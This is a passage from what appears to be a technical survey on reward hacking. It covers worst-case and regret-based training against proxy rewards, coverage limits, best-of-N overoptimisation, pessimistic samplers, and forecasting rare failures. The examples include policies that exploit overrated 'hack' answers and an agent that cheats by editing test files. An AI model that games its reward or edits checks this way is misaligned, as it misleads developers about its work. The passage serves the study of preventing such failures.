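| True reward B | −0.54 | 0.36 | 8.90 |

A and B both rank the second state above the first, as the proxy does. They give very different values to the third state, which is so rare that its value barely affects the correlation.

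A policy that always chooses the second state has $m=0.85$ and $\chi^2=1/0.495-1=1.02$. Its guaranteed gain is

$$0.8\times0.85-0.6\times\sqrt{1.02-0.73}\approx0.36$$

A policy that always chooses the third state has a far higher proxy score, with $m=4.45$, but its chi-squared divergence is 99. Its guarantee is

$$0.8\times4.45-0.6\times\sqrt{99-19.8}\approx-1.78$$

These are also the lower of the two possible rewards for each state in the table, as they should be if the formula is exact. ORPO's bound gives 0.31 and −1.90 for the same two policies.

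A policy can also divide its time between states. In the next table, every policy spends the rest of its time in the second state.

| Policy | Time in third state | Standardised proxy score | Gain under A | Gain under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the second state | 0% | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Best for the max-min objective | 5.7% | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Best for ORPO | 9.2% | 1.18 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
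| Best for the proxy alone | 100% | 4.45 | −1.78 | 8.90 |

The max-min policy visits the rare state nearly six times as often as the reference policy, so training for the worst case doesn't simply forbid unfamiliar behaviour. Its penalty is zero because its visits shift exactly in line with the proxy. ORPO goes a little further, so its guaranteed gain is lower. Both policies avoid the proxy maximiser's disastrous result under A but miss most of the value the third state would have under B.

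### Limiting the adversary to known features

An adversary who can choose any reward function may choose an absurd one. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the worst reward could penalise a particular combination of speeds for no reason a traffic engineer would recognise. Training against absurd rewards makes a policy more cautious than it needs to be.

Liu and colleagues therefore offer a *linear* version, in which the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, $R=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. For traffic, the features of the proxy are speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The adversary can choose only the weights $\theta$, which must still produce the assumed correlation. The algorithm transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated under the reference policy. It can then calculate each weight separately, and many are zero.

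The remaining weights show which features a policy is most vulnerable to, and a developer could use them to repair the proxy. Reading them takes some care, because the algorithm keeps the weights non-negative after the transformation, which isn't the same as keeping the weights on the original features non-negative.

The smaller set also weakens the protection if the list of features is incomplete. In the traffic simulation, the true reward depends on commute time, which isn't one of the proxy's three features. There may be no weighting of those features that reproduces the true reward, in which case it lies outside the set and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

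### Results against ORPO and an ensemble

Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used, with five training runs each. They compared it with ORPO, with a version of ORPO that spends more effort on estimating the ratio $L$, and, for the language model, with an ensemble of reward models. They did not test the linear version on insulin dosing or the language model because those rewards have only one feature.

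The max-min policies had the highest worst-case reward, followed by the linear version. When the adversary could choose only linear rewards, the order was reversed. The fuller training also improved ORPO's worst-case reward, so part of the original method's weakness came from poor estimates rather than its objective. The ensemble improved the language model's true reward only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case reward was lower than the max-min policy's.

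These wins are less impressive than they sound because the new methods maximise the worst-case reward and ORPO does not. They show that the optimisation works. The comparison also leaves out trajectories that enter situations the reference policy never visited. Liu and colleagues claim only that their methods are competitive with the others on the true reward, which determines whether a policy is hacking.

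Two further tests are more informative. In the first, the adversary could use the features of the true reward, including some that the proxy lacked, such as political cost in the pandemic simulation. The general max-min policies lost very little, but the linear ones got noticeably worse, as we would expect if the features they trained on were incomplete.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features at each of several correlations, and scored the trained traffic and pandemic policies on all of them. The general max-min policy had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. The linear version did best near the correlation it was trained for. Neither method maximises the average over random rewards, so this result is better evidence of robustness than the worst-case scores. But the random rewards all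 satisfy the same kind of correlation constraint as the training set, so the test doesn't show what happens when that assumption fails.

A more direct approach would be to train a policy on many sampled proxies at different correlations. Liu and colleagues point out that a small sample could miss the rewards that matter, and a large one would slow training. Sampling rewards with a chosen correlation is also difficult in large environments.

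### Guessing the correlation

The developer has to supply $r$ before training, and the three-state example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose the true reward is A, so the real correlation is 0.8, but the developer assumes 0.95. The max-min method now makes the policy spend all its time in the third state and calculates a worst-case gain of 1.45, but the policy loses 1.78.

Measuring the correlation on a sample may not prevent this mistake. If the developer obtains true rewards for 100 randomly chosen moments of the reference policy's behaviour, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in the third state. In that case, the proxy and the true reward appear perfectly correlated.

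Underestimating the correlation $r$ is safer than overestimating it. For any policy that raises the proxy score, the guaranteed gain increases with $r$, so a guarantee calculated for 0.6 still holds if the real correlation is 0.8. But the policy may miss improvements that a more accurate guess would have allowed.

Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to find the best $r$. They trained policies at several values for each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. The selected values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for tomato watering and the language model, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin dosing. Unlike the tuning of ORPO, this procedure doesn't require the true reward, but it doesn't measure the real correlation. If a developer scored each policy at its own assumed $r$ and optimised perfectly, they would always select the highest $r$, because the guarantee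 rises with $r$. The actual search didn't always do so, since it selected low values in three environments, but those values aren't evidence that the true correlation is low.

### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

The max-min policy in the three-state example is guaranteed a gain of 0.85. If B is the true reward, the best policy would gain 8.90, so the max-min policy has a regret of 8.05. The policy that minimises the largest regret spends 75% of its time in the third state, which limits the regret to 2.10 under either reward. But if A is the true reward, this policy ends up 1.09 standard deviations below the reference policy. Minimising regret here means accepting a risk of reward hacking to give up less of the possible gain if B is the true reward.

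Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the proxy is right. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that optimizing worst-case value makes language models too cautious and that regret is the better target. They define their uncertainty set by *Wasserstein distance* instead of correlation. The set contains all distributions of rewards within a certain distance of the proxy, measured by how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

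For a single prompt, this reduces to a simple rule. If the proxy gives the possible answers scores $\tilde R_1,\dots,\tilde R_n$, the adversary may change these scores by a total of at most $\delta$. For a policy that gives answer $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the two criteria are

$$\text{worst-case value}=\sum_i\pi_i\tilde R_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

$$\text{worst-case regret}=\delta+\max_i\big(\tilde R_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\tilde R_i$$

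An adversary trying to reduce value lowers the score of the policy's most frequent answer, whereas one trying to increase regret raises the score of a good answer that the policy rarely gives. Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta=2$.

| Training target | Probabilities of the three answers | Average proxy score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
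| Proxy score | 100%, 0%, 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Training for worst-case value splits the probability equally between the top two answers, although the proxy prefers the first. Training for regret also hedges, but it keeps more of the proxy's ranking. Wang and colleagues call the solution *water-filling*. Each lower-ranked answer gets a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, here 1.5, and the top answer gets the rest. A larger $\delta$ lowers the threshold, so more answers get some probability.

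A real language model has too many possible answers to list, so the algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds a bonus to their proxy scores. The bonus is largest for answers with a high score and a low probability. The algorithm then applies GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with the others in its group. The "soft" version spreads the bonus over the group, while the "hard" version gives it all to one answer. In the best-performing variant, $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the proxy is likely to be less accurate there.

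Wang and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and used a larger reward model as the gold standard, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs of answers. The table shows how much each method's highest gold score during training improved on the starting model's, averaged over five runs. It omits two other methods, which scored 0.96 and 0.87.

| Method | Highest gold score | Proxy score at that point |
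|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing $\delta$ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Worst-case value did worse than ordinary training, which supports the complaint that it is too cautious. Regret did better than value with either kind of bonus, but regret with the hard bonus was worse than plain GRPO. The advantage over ordinary training therefore came from the soft bonus and the growing $\delta$ as well as from regret.

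The best regret method raised the peak by 0.16 points over GRPO, but every method could still over-optimise and get worse after moving too far from the starting model. A developer would need to know when to stop, and the scores in the table assume stopping at the best moment. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to set the initial $\delta$ and tune the other settings, though they didn't train on the gold model. This tuning makes their scores more optimistic than scores from a held-out set would be.

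Regret also protects less well against a rare answer that the proxy badly overrates. ORPO and the max-min method penalise a policy for moving towards such an answer, whereas the regret bonus increases the answer's reward as long as its probability is low. As $\delta$ becomes very large, the ideal policy gives every answer the same probability, including gibberish that the starting model would almost never write.

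Wang and colleagues prove that regret training earns at least as much true reward as training for worst-case value when the proxy ranks every answer to a prompt correctly. This is a strong assumption for reward hacking, where the proxy usually ranks a bad answer first. Suppose the first of the three answers is a hack with a true reward of 1, and the proxy is right about the other two. The policy trained for worst-case value earns 1.5, the one trained for regret earns 1.25, and the one trained on the proxy alone earns 1. Regret training still does better than training on the proxy alone, but its policy gives the hack three times out of four.

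## How does poor coverage of rare states weaken these methods?

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a state that rarely appears in the data. If it overrates that state, optimisation tends to lead a policy there. Worst-case methods share this weakness, because developers usually work out the worst case from the same data.

### How a small average error becomes a large loss

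Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model is correct in every state except one, which it overrates by 1. If that state makes up 1% of the data, the model's mean squared error is only 0.01. But if a policy moves to that state and stays there, the model overrates its reward by 1 at every step once there.

The *coverage coefficient* of a policy $\pi$ measures how much it relies on behaviour that is rare under the reference policy:

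$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. For a policy that acts over many steps, occupancy measures replace the two probabilities. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy itself, and in general it equals $1+\chi^2$, so ORPO's chi-squared penalty is also a penalty on poor coverage. A policy that stays in the 1% state has a coefficient of $1/0.01=100$.

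If $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average size of the error that a new policy meets:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[|\hat r-r|\big]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example, the bound is $\sqrt{100\times0.01}=1$, which equals the model's error under the policy. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A model that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere has the same mean squared error of 0.01, and so the same bound, but its error is only 0.1 under any policy.

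A lower average error doesn't necessarily make the model safer to optimise against. If the overrated state made up one case in 10,000, the mean squared error would fall to 0.0001, but the coverage coefficient would rise to 10,000 and the policy could still reach that state, where the error is 1.

A reward model can have lower training error than another and still make worse decisions. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) construct an example of this with two prompts and two possible answers. We can think of one prompt as an easy question, on which any answer earns a high reward, and the other as a hard question.

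| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Hard question | 0.125 | 0 |

The first answer scores 0.125 higher than the second on both questions, but the reference policy gives it 75% of the time on the hard question and only 25% of the time on the easy one. In the data, the first answer therefore averages 0.31 and the second 0.56.

The learner has to choose between two reward functions that score each answer the same way regardless of the question. The first scores the two answers 0.31 and 0.56, and the second scores them 0.125 and 0. Ordinary regression selects the first because its mean squared error is 0.11, compared with 0.28 for the second. Using that function, the learner picks the worse answer to both questions.

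Fitting the difference in reward between two answers to the same question avoids this mistake, because the difference is 0.125 in both cases. Lee and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 prompts with three reward models as the standard. With 512 labelled answers per training prompt, fitting differences reduced regret by 10%, 13% and 24%. But this method requires data in which the relevant answers appear side by side. In a simulation where such pairs were rare and absolute rewards weren't misleading, fitting the absolute rewards worked better.

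### Losses that no learner can avoid

Even a cleverer learner sometimes can't avoid the loss. Suppose a reward model scores a common answer and a rare one at 0.5 each. The score is right for the common answer, but the rare one is really worth either 1 or 0, and the learner has no way to tell which. A learner that gives the rare answer with probability $q$ loses $0.5(1-q)$ if that answer is good and $0.5q$ if it is bad. Whatever $q$ is, at least one of these losses is 0.25 or more. Yet if the rare answer makes up 1% of the data, the reward model's mean squared error is only 0.0025.

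Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. For any method that selects answers using a fixed, imperfect reward model, and any achievable coverage coefficient $C$ of at least 16, some case has a regret of at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a lower bound for learners that also see $N$ noisy rewards. The learner has a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate reward functions, the closest of which has a mean squared error of exactly $\varepsilon^2$. It may use any procedure and output any policy. For some problem with coverage coefficient at most $C$, every learner faces a possible true reward on which its expected regret is at least

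$$\frac1{48}\left(\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2|\mathcal F|}{N}}\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. There is also at least a one-in-eight chance that the regret reaches half this amount.

In the construction, the reference policy gives one of two answers with probability $1/C$. This rare answer is slightly better than the common one on some prompts and slightly worse on others. On half of the data, the candidate functions can represent the rare answer as better or worse, but there are too few examples to tell which is true, which produces the term with $N$. On the other half, all the candidates treat the two answers as equal, which produces the term with $\varepsilon^2$.

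The theorem assumes $C\ge2$, $N\ge C\log_2|\mathcal F|$, and $\varepsilon^2\le R_{\max}^2/(32C)$. With $C=100$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the last condition limits the mean squared error to about 0.0003, and the first term then guarantees a regret of only 0.004. The theorem is therefore more informative about how the loss grows than about its size. At a fixed average error, the unavoidable loss grows with $\sqrt C$, and keeping the second term constant requires data in proportion to $C$.

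This is also a worst-case result over problems, and the number of prompts in the hard problem can grow with the amount of data, so it doesn't imply that a particular problem will stay unsolved however much data developers collect. It is consistent with work by Amortila and co-authors (2024), who avoid the extra factor of $\sqrt C$ when they can bound the largest error instead of the average one. In the hard problem, the largest error is $\sqrt{2C\varepsilon^2}$, and the loss is proportional to it. Poor coverage would be much less of a risk if a developer could limit a reward model's error on every possible answer, but an average over test data doesn't provide such a limit.

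### Why pessimism needs less coverage

A *greedy* policy gives whichever answer the reward model scores highest. A *pessimistic* policy first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In the version that Lee and colleagues analyse, the penalty is $\gamma\sqrt{C^\pi-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a limit on the root-mean-square error in comparing answers to the same prompt. The regret of the two policies is at most

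$$2\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}-1}\ \text{ (greedy)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\gamma\sqrt{C^*-1}\ \text{ (pessimistic)}$$

$C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. $C_{\text{all}}$ depends on the rarest answer to each prompt that would score highest under any candidate reward function. Greedy selection therefore needs good data on every answer that might look best, while pessimism needs it only on the answers that are best.

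In an example with $\gamma=0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. If the common answer is best, the pessimistic method has regret of at most 0.02. The bound for the greedy method is 1.99, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

If the rare answer is best, both bounds are 1.99. The penalty is 0.995 for the rare answer and 0.01 for the common one, so a pessimistic policy will choose the rare answer only if its score is at least 0.985 higher. It would therefore reject a rare answer that was truly 0.9 better. The method also needs a reasonable value for $\gamma$, which developers may not know.

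### Why best-of-N sampling fails when N is large

The effect of best-of-$n$ sampling on coverage is easy to calculate. Suppose 94% of a language model's answers are ordinary and worth 5 out of 10, 5% are excellent and worth 8, and the reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% are hacks, which are worth 2 but get a score of 10. Best-of-$n$ sampling selects the answer with the highest score, so it selects a hack whenever the $n$ answers include one.

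| Number of answers | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| 10 | 6.58 | 5.81 |
| 22 | 7.63 | 6.04 |
| 100 | 9.26 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

The first few samples help mostly by finding excellent answers. After 22 samples, the growing risk of including a hack outweighs this benefit, and over-optimisation begins.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for any comparison policy with coverage coefficient $C$ and a large enough sample, the regret is at most a constant times

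$$R_{\max}\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, and the second comes from the reward model's errors. Choosing the best of $N$ answers can make any one answer at most $N$ times as likely as before. The resulting policy therefore has a coverage coefficient of at most $N$, which replaces $C^\pi$ in the earlier bound.

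A larger $N$ widens the search but also loosens the limit on exploiting errors. With the best compromise, regret scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues show that no choice of $N$ can guarantee a faster rate in general. The lower bound for all methods scales as $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Best-of-n sampling can be close to optimal if the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives no answer a much lower probability than the comparison policy $\pi^*$ does. This condition limits the largest value of the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all answers, rather than its average. If the ratio is at most $C_\infty$, about $C_\infty\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ samples are enough to keep the regret to at most about $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

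On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the largest and average ratios can be the same. If 5% of a model's answers are correct, a policy that gives only those answers, in their original proportions, makes each one 20 times as likely. When some correct answers are much better than others, the best policy may give mostly the few best, and the largest ratio can be far greater than the average.

### A pessimistic sampler

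Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the size of the search from the degree of caution. It aims to maximise the proxy score minus $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The ideal policy for this target is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,w(y),\qquad w(y)=\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method approximates this policy without retraining the language model.

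1. Draw $N$ answers from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average weight $w$ of the sampled answers is 1.
3. Go through a fresh set of $N$ answers and accept each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M=(R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$. Return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the reference policy.

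In the example with hacks, setting $\beta=0.2$ gives a threshold of 5. Ordinary answers get a weight of 0, excellent ones 15 and hacks 25, so the acceptance probabilities are 0%, 60% and 100%. The sampler accepts one answer in 25 on average. A larger $N$ makes the sampler less likely to run out of answers, but doesn't make it keep searching for a higher score. The final answer is excellent 75% of the time and a hack 25% of the time.

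| Method | Ordinary | Excellent | Hack | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 22 | 25.6% | 54.5% | 19.8% | 6.04 |
| KL penalty at its best strength | 74.8% | 16.6% | 8.6% | 5.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty at its best strength | 0% | 75% | 25% | 6.50 |

The KL penalty does worst because it multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its score. A penalty weak enough to favour excellent answers over ordinary ones favours hacks far more. The number of draws needed to sample from the KL-penalised policy can also grow exponentially with $R_{\max}/\beta$, while for the chi-squared version it grows roughly in proportion.

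All three settings in the table rely on knowing the true rewards. With $\beta=1$, the chi-squared method would be too cautious and score 5.40, and with $\beta=0.02$ it would always return a hack. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $\beta$, regret stays below an upper bound however large $N$ becomes. With the right $\beta$, this upper bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but finding that $\beta$ requires knowing the coverage coefficient and the reward model's error.

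Their experiments used GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy, a small model called Phi-3-Mini. The first figure in each cell is for the pessimistic sampler, and the second is for the best of 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
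| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic sampler scored higher than best-of-n in eight of the 12 comparisons, but the margins of error overlapped in all except one, OASST on GSM8K. The comparison also favoured the sampler, because Huang and colleagues used its best $\beta$ but fixed the number of answers for best-of-n at a very high value. They suspect the differences were small because these tasks have only right and wrong answers, so best-of-n should do well. The sampler helped most clearly with the weakest reward model, where choosing from 8,192 answers made GSM8K accuracy worse than not selecting at all.

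### Adjusting the pessimism to each prompt

The same degree of caution may be too much for some prompts and too little for others, so *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it for each prompt based on the highest proxy scores among its sampled answers.

The method scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then compares the top $K$ scores with the next one down, using the *Hill estimator*:

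$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\ln\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $\kappa_0$ is a constant. A large $\hat\kappa$ means many answers score close to the maximum. The method treats this as a high risk of reward hacking and moves $\alpha$ towards 2, where an answer's weight rises only linearly with its score. A small $\hat\kappa$ means answers near the maximum are very rare, and $\alpha$ moves towards 1, where the weight rises exponentially.

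Suppose a prompt's top four scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92. Then $\hat\kappa=1.39$, and with $\kappa_0=0.1$ the method sets $\alpha$ to 1.93, which is close to full pessimism. For a prompt whose top four scores are 0.62, 0.61, 0.605 and 0.60, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.03 and $\alpha$ is 1.23.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three language models on the same mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks, using up to 1,024 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, the true reward of best-of-n eventually fell, and the fixed pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule and did not later fall as best-of-n did. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, although another reward model supplied the "true" reward there.

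Some of the advantage may come from how they define the pessimistic rule. Their formula makes the weight proportional to the score and leaves out the threshold that Huang and colleagues subtract. In the example with hacks, the rule would score 5.17 without the threshold and 6.50 with it. If the experiments used the formula as written, the rule would almost certainly level off early.

The Hill estimate also describes only the proxy scores, so it can't show whether high scores are deserved. Many answers may score near the maximum because the question is easy or because the reward model overrates them all. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers, that it can be distorted when scores form several clusters, and that developers need validation data to set its constants.

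### States outside the data

Best-of-n sampling can return only answers that the reference policy sometimes writes, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning may reach states that the reference policy never visits. In those states, the ratio $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ between the two policies' occupancy measures has a denominator of zero.

In max-min training against correlated rewards, the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily bad in any state the reference policy never visits, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* acknowledges. The assumed correlation, mean and standard deviation are all averages over the reference policy's behaviour, so these states don't affect them. Strictly speaking, any policy that ever enters such a state has an infinitely bad worst case, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover these policies.

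In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio from samples, and the estimate is usually finite. A common approach is to train a *discriminator*, a classifier that tries to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action. If it sees equal numbers of samples from both and gives probability $d$ to the new policy, the ratio is

$$L=\frac{d}{1-d}$$

This formula is very sensitive when $d$ is close to 1. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a state and the new policy spends all of its time there. The correct output is 0.990, which gives a ratio of 100. An output of 0.97 gives a ratio of only 32.

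Such an error can make a disastrous policy look like a large, guaranteed improvement. In the earlier three-state example, staying in the rare state had a guaranteed gain of −1.78 standard deviations, but with a ratio of 32 instead of 100, the same formula gives about +1.5. Max-min training searches for policies with a high estimated guarantee, so it is likely to find states where the discriminator underestimates the ratio, and the policy can then exploit the penalty like any other proxy.

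A finite sample may also miss states that the reference policy rarely visits. The discriminator then can't distinguish them from states the policy never visits, and its output depends on how it extrapolates and how long it trains. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate occupancy estimates are crucial for robustness, which ORPO's improvement with fuller training also suggests.

### Remedies and their costs

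The simplest remedy is to collect more data from the reference policy, but this is inefficient. If a state appears once in 10,000 samples, collecting 100 examples of it takes about a million samples. Almost all of the extra labels go to situations the reward model already handles well.

Developers use labels better when they deliberately sample rare states. If they raise the share of the overrated state in the first example from 1% to 50%, the coverage coefficient of a policy that stays there falls from 100 to 2. If the reward model's error in that state remained 1, its mean squared error would rise from 0.01 to 0.5. The old model is no safer, but the mistake is easier to detect, and retraining on the new sample gives much more weight to correcting it.

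To cover rare states, developers must know which ones to sample and be able to reach them safely. They can start a simulated car stopped on an on-ramp, but they can't put real patients into dangerous glucose ranges. With a fixed budget, labelling more rare states also leaves fewer labels for common ones. If cases are generated automatically, as ACCEL did with mazes, developers don't need to know as much about the rare states in advance, but they still need a correct reward in them.

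Another way to broaden the data is to change the reference policy. Hsu and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model on its own best-of-n answers, which makes high-scoring answers more common and easier to find later, but the proxy selects those answers. In the example with hacks, a model that learned to imitate the best of 22 answers would produce hacks 20% of the time instead of 1%. The coverage coefficient of a policy that always hacks would then fall from 100 to 5, so a penalty for moving away from the new reference policy would be much less effective at preventing hacks.

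Penalizing a policy for leaving the data requires no new labels, but it blocks good changes along with bad ones because the data don't show which unfamiliar states are valuable. A better insulin policy might keep patients in a range that the old policy rarely achieved, and a strong penalty would discourage this as it would any other departure. The penalty also needs a suitable strength and a good estimate of the density ratio, and both are hardest to check in the states that matter most.

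Developers can combine the approaches by starting with a penalty, identifying which unfamiliar states the policy would enter if the penalty were weaker, and collecting labels there. If the labels confirm that a state is good, they can add it to the reference data and relax the penalty. For future research, Huang and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a method for selecting answers can query the true reward or a high-quality checker as it searches. This would direct expensive checks to the answers that optimisation tends to select, but someone would still have to supply reliable judgements in unfamiliar cases.

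## Can an evaluation detect failures too rare to appear in it?

If a failure never occurs in an evaluation, the pass rate can only put an upper limit on how common it is. Developers can sometimes learn more by measuring how close the system came to failing, or by searching for failures and adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for the search. Both approaches need assumptions about the untested cases.

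Suppose an agent cheats whenever it finds a test file it can edit, and this happens once in 10,000 episodes. The chance that it never happens in 1,000 test episodes is $(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx90\%$. In a million episodes of deployment, the agent would cheat about 100 times.

If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, it passes $m$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of about $3/m$. After 1,000 passes with no failures, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure per million uses, the developer would need about three million tests, all passed.

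Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a formula for the chance that testing misses a problem that users then meet. If a share $\varepsilon$ of cases belongs to a rare kind, the chance that $m$ tests contain none of them and $N$ uses contain at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right]\approx e^{-m\varepsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\varepsilon}\right)$$

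The table applies this to 1,000 tests and a million uses.

| Frequency of the rare case | Expected number in tests | Expected number in use | Chance that only users meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10% |

The chance is above 50% for any failure frequency between about 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 1.4 million. It is lower for rarer failures because they probably won't occur in a million uses either.

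Taking the lowest score over several sets doesn't help if none of them contains the rare case. Ten sets of 1,000 episodes, all drawn the same way, amount to 10,000 tests, which still miss a 1-in-10,000 case 37% of the time. If every test file in all ten sets is read-only, no amount of testing on them will show what the agent does with an editable one.

Even if a rare failure appears once in a set of 1,000 cases, it lowers that set's score by only 0.1 points out of 100. At a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so nobody would notice the drop. The lowest score across sets reliably reflects a rare case only if that case has its own set, which developers can build only if they already suspect the problem.

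Researchers have developed three ways to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in an evaluation: extrapolation, importance sampling and black-box estimation. They have tested these methods mostly on harmful, unlikely or overlong outputs, and not on reward hacking. To use them for reward hacking, developers would also need a way to identify hacks.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that refuses a harmful request once might still comply one time in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given bad output its *elicitation probability*. This measures how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, even when no failures occur in the test.

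They convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$ and look at the ten highest scores in the test. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Setting $S=1/n$ and solving for the score gives a forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts, $-(\ln n+b)/a$.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third in size, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

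In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error was much smaller, at 0.06 orders of magnitude, for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions such as seeking power.

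The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Even when the distribution is the same, a small test may by chance contain none of the rare cases. Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in the forecast of the highest score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G$$

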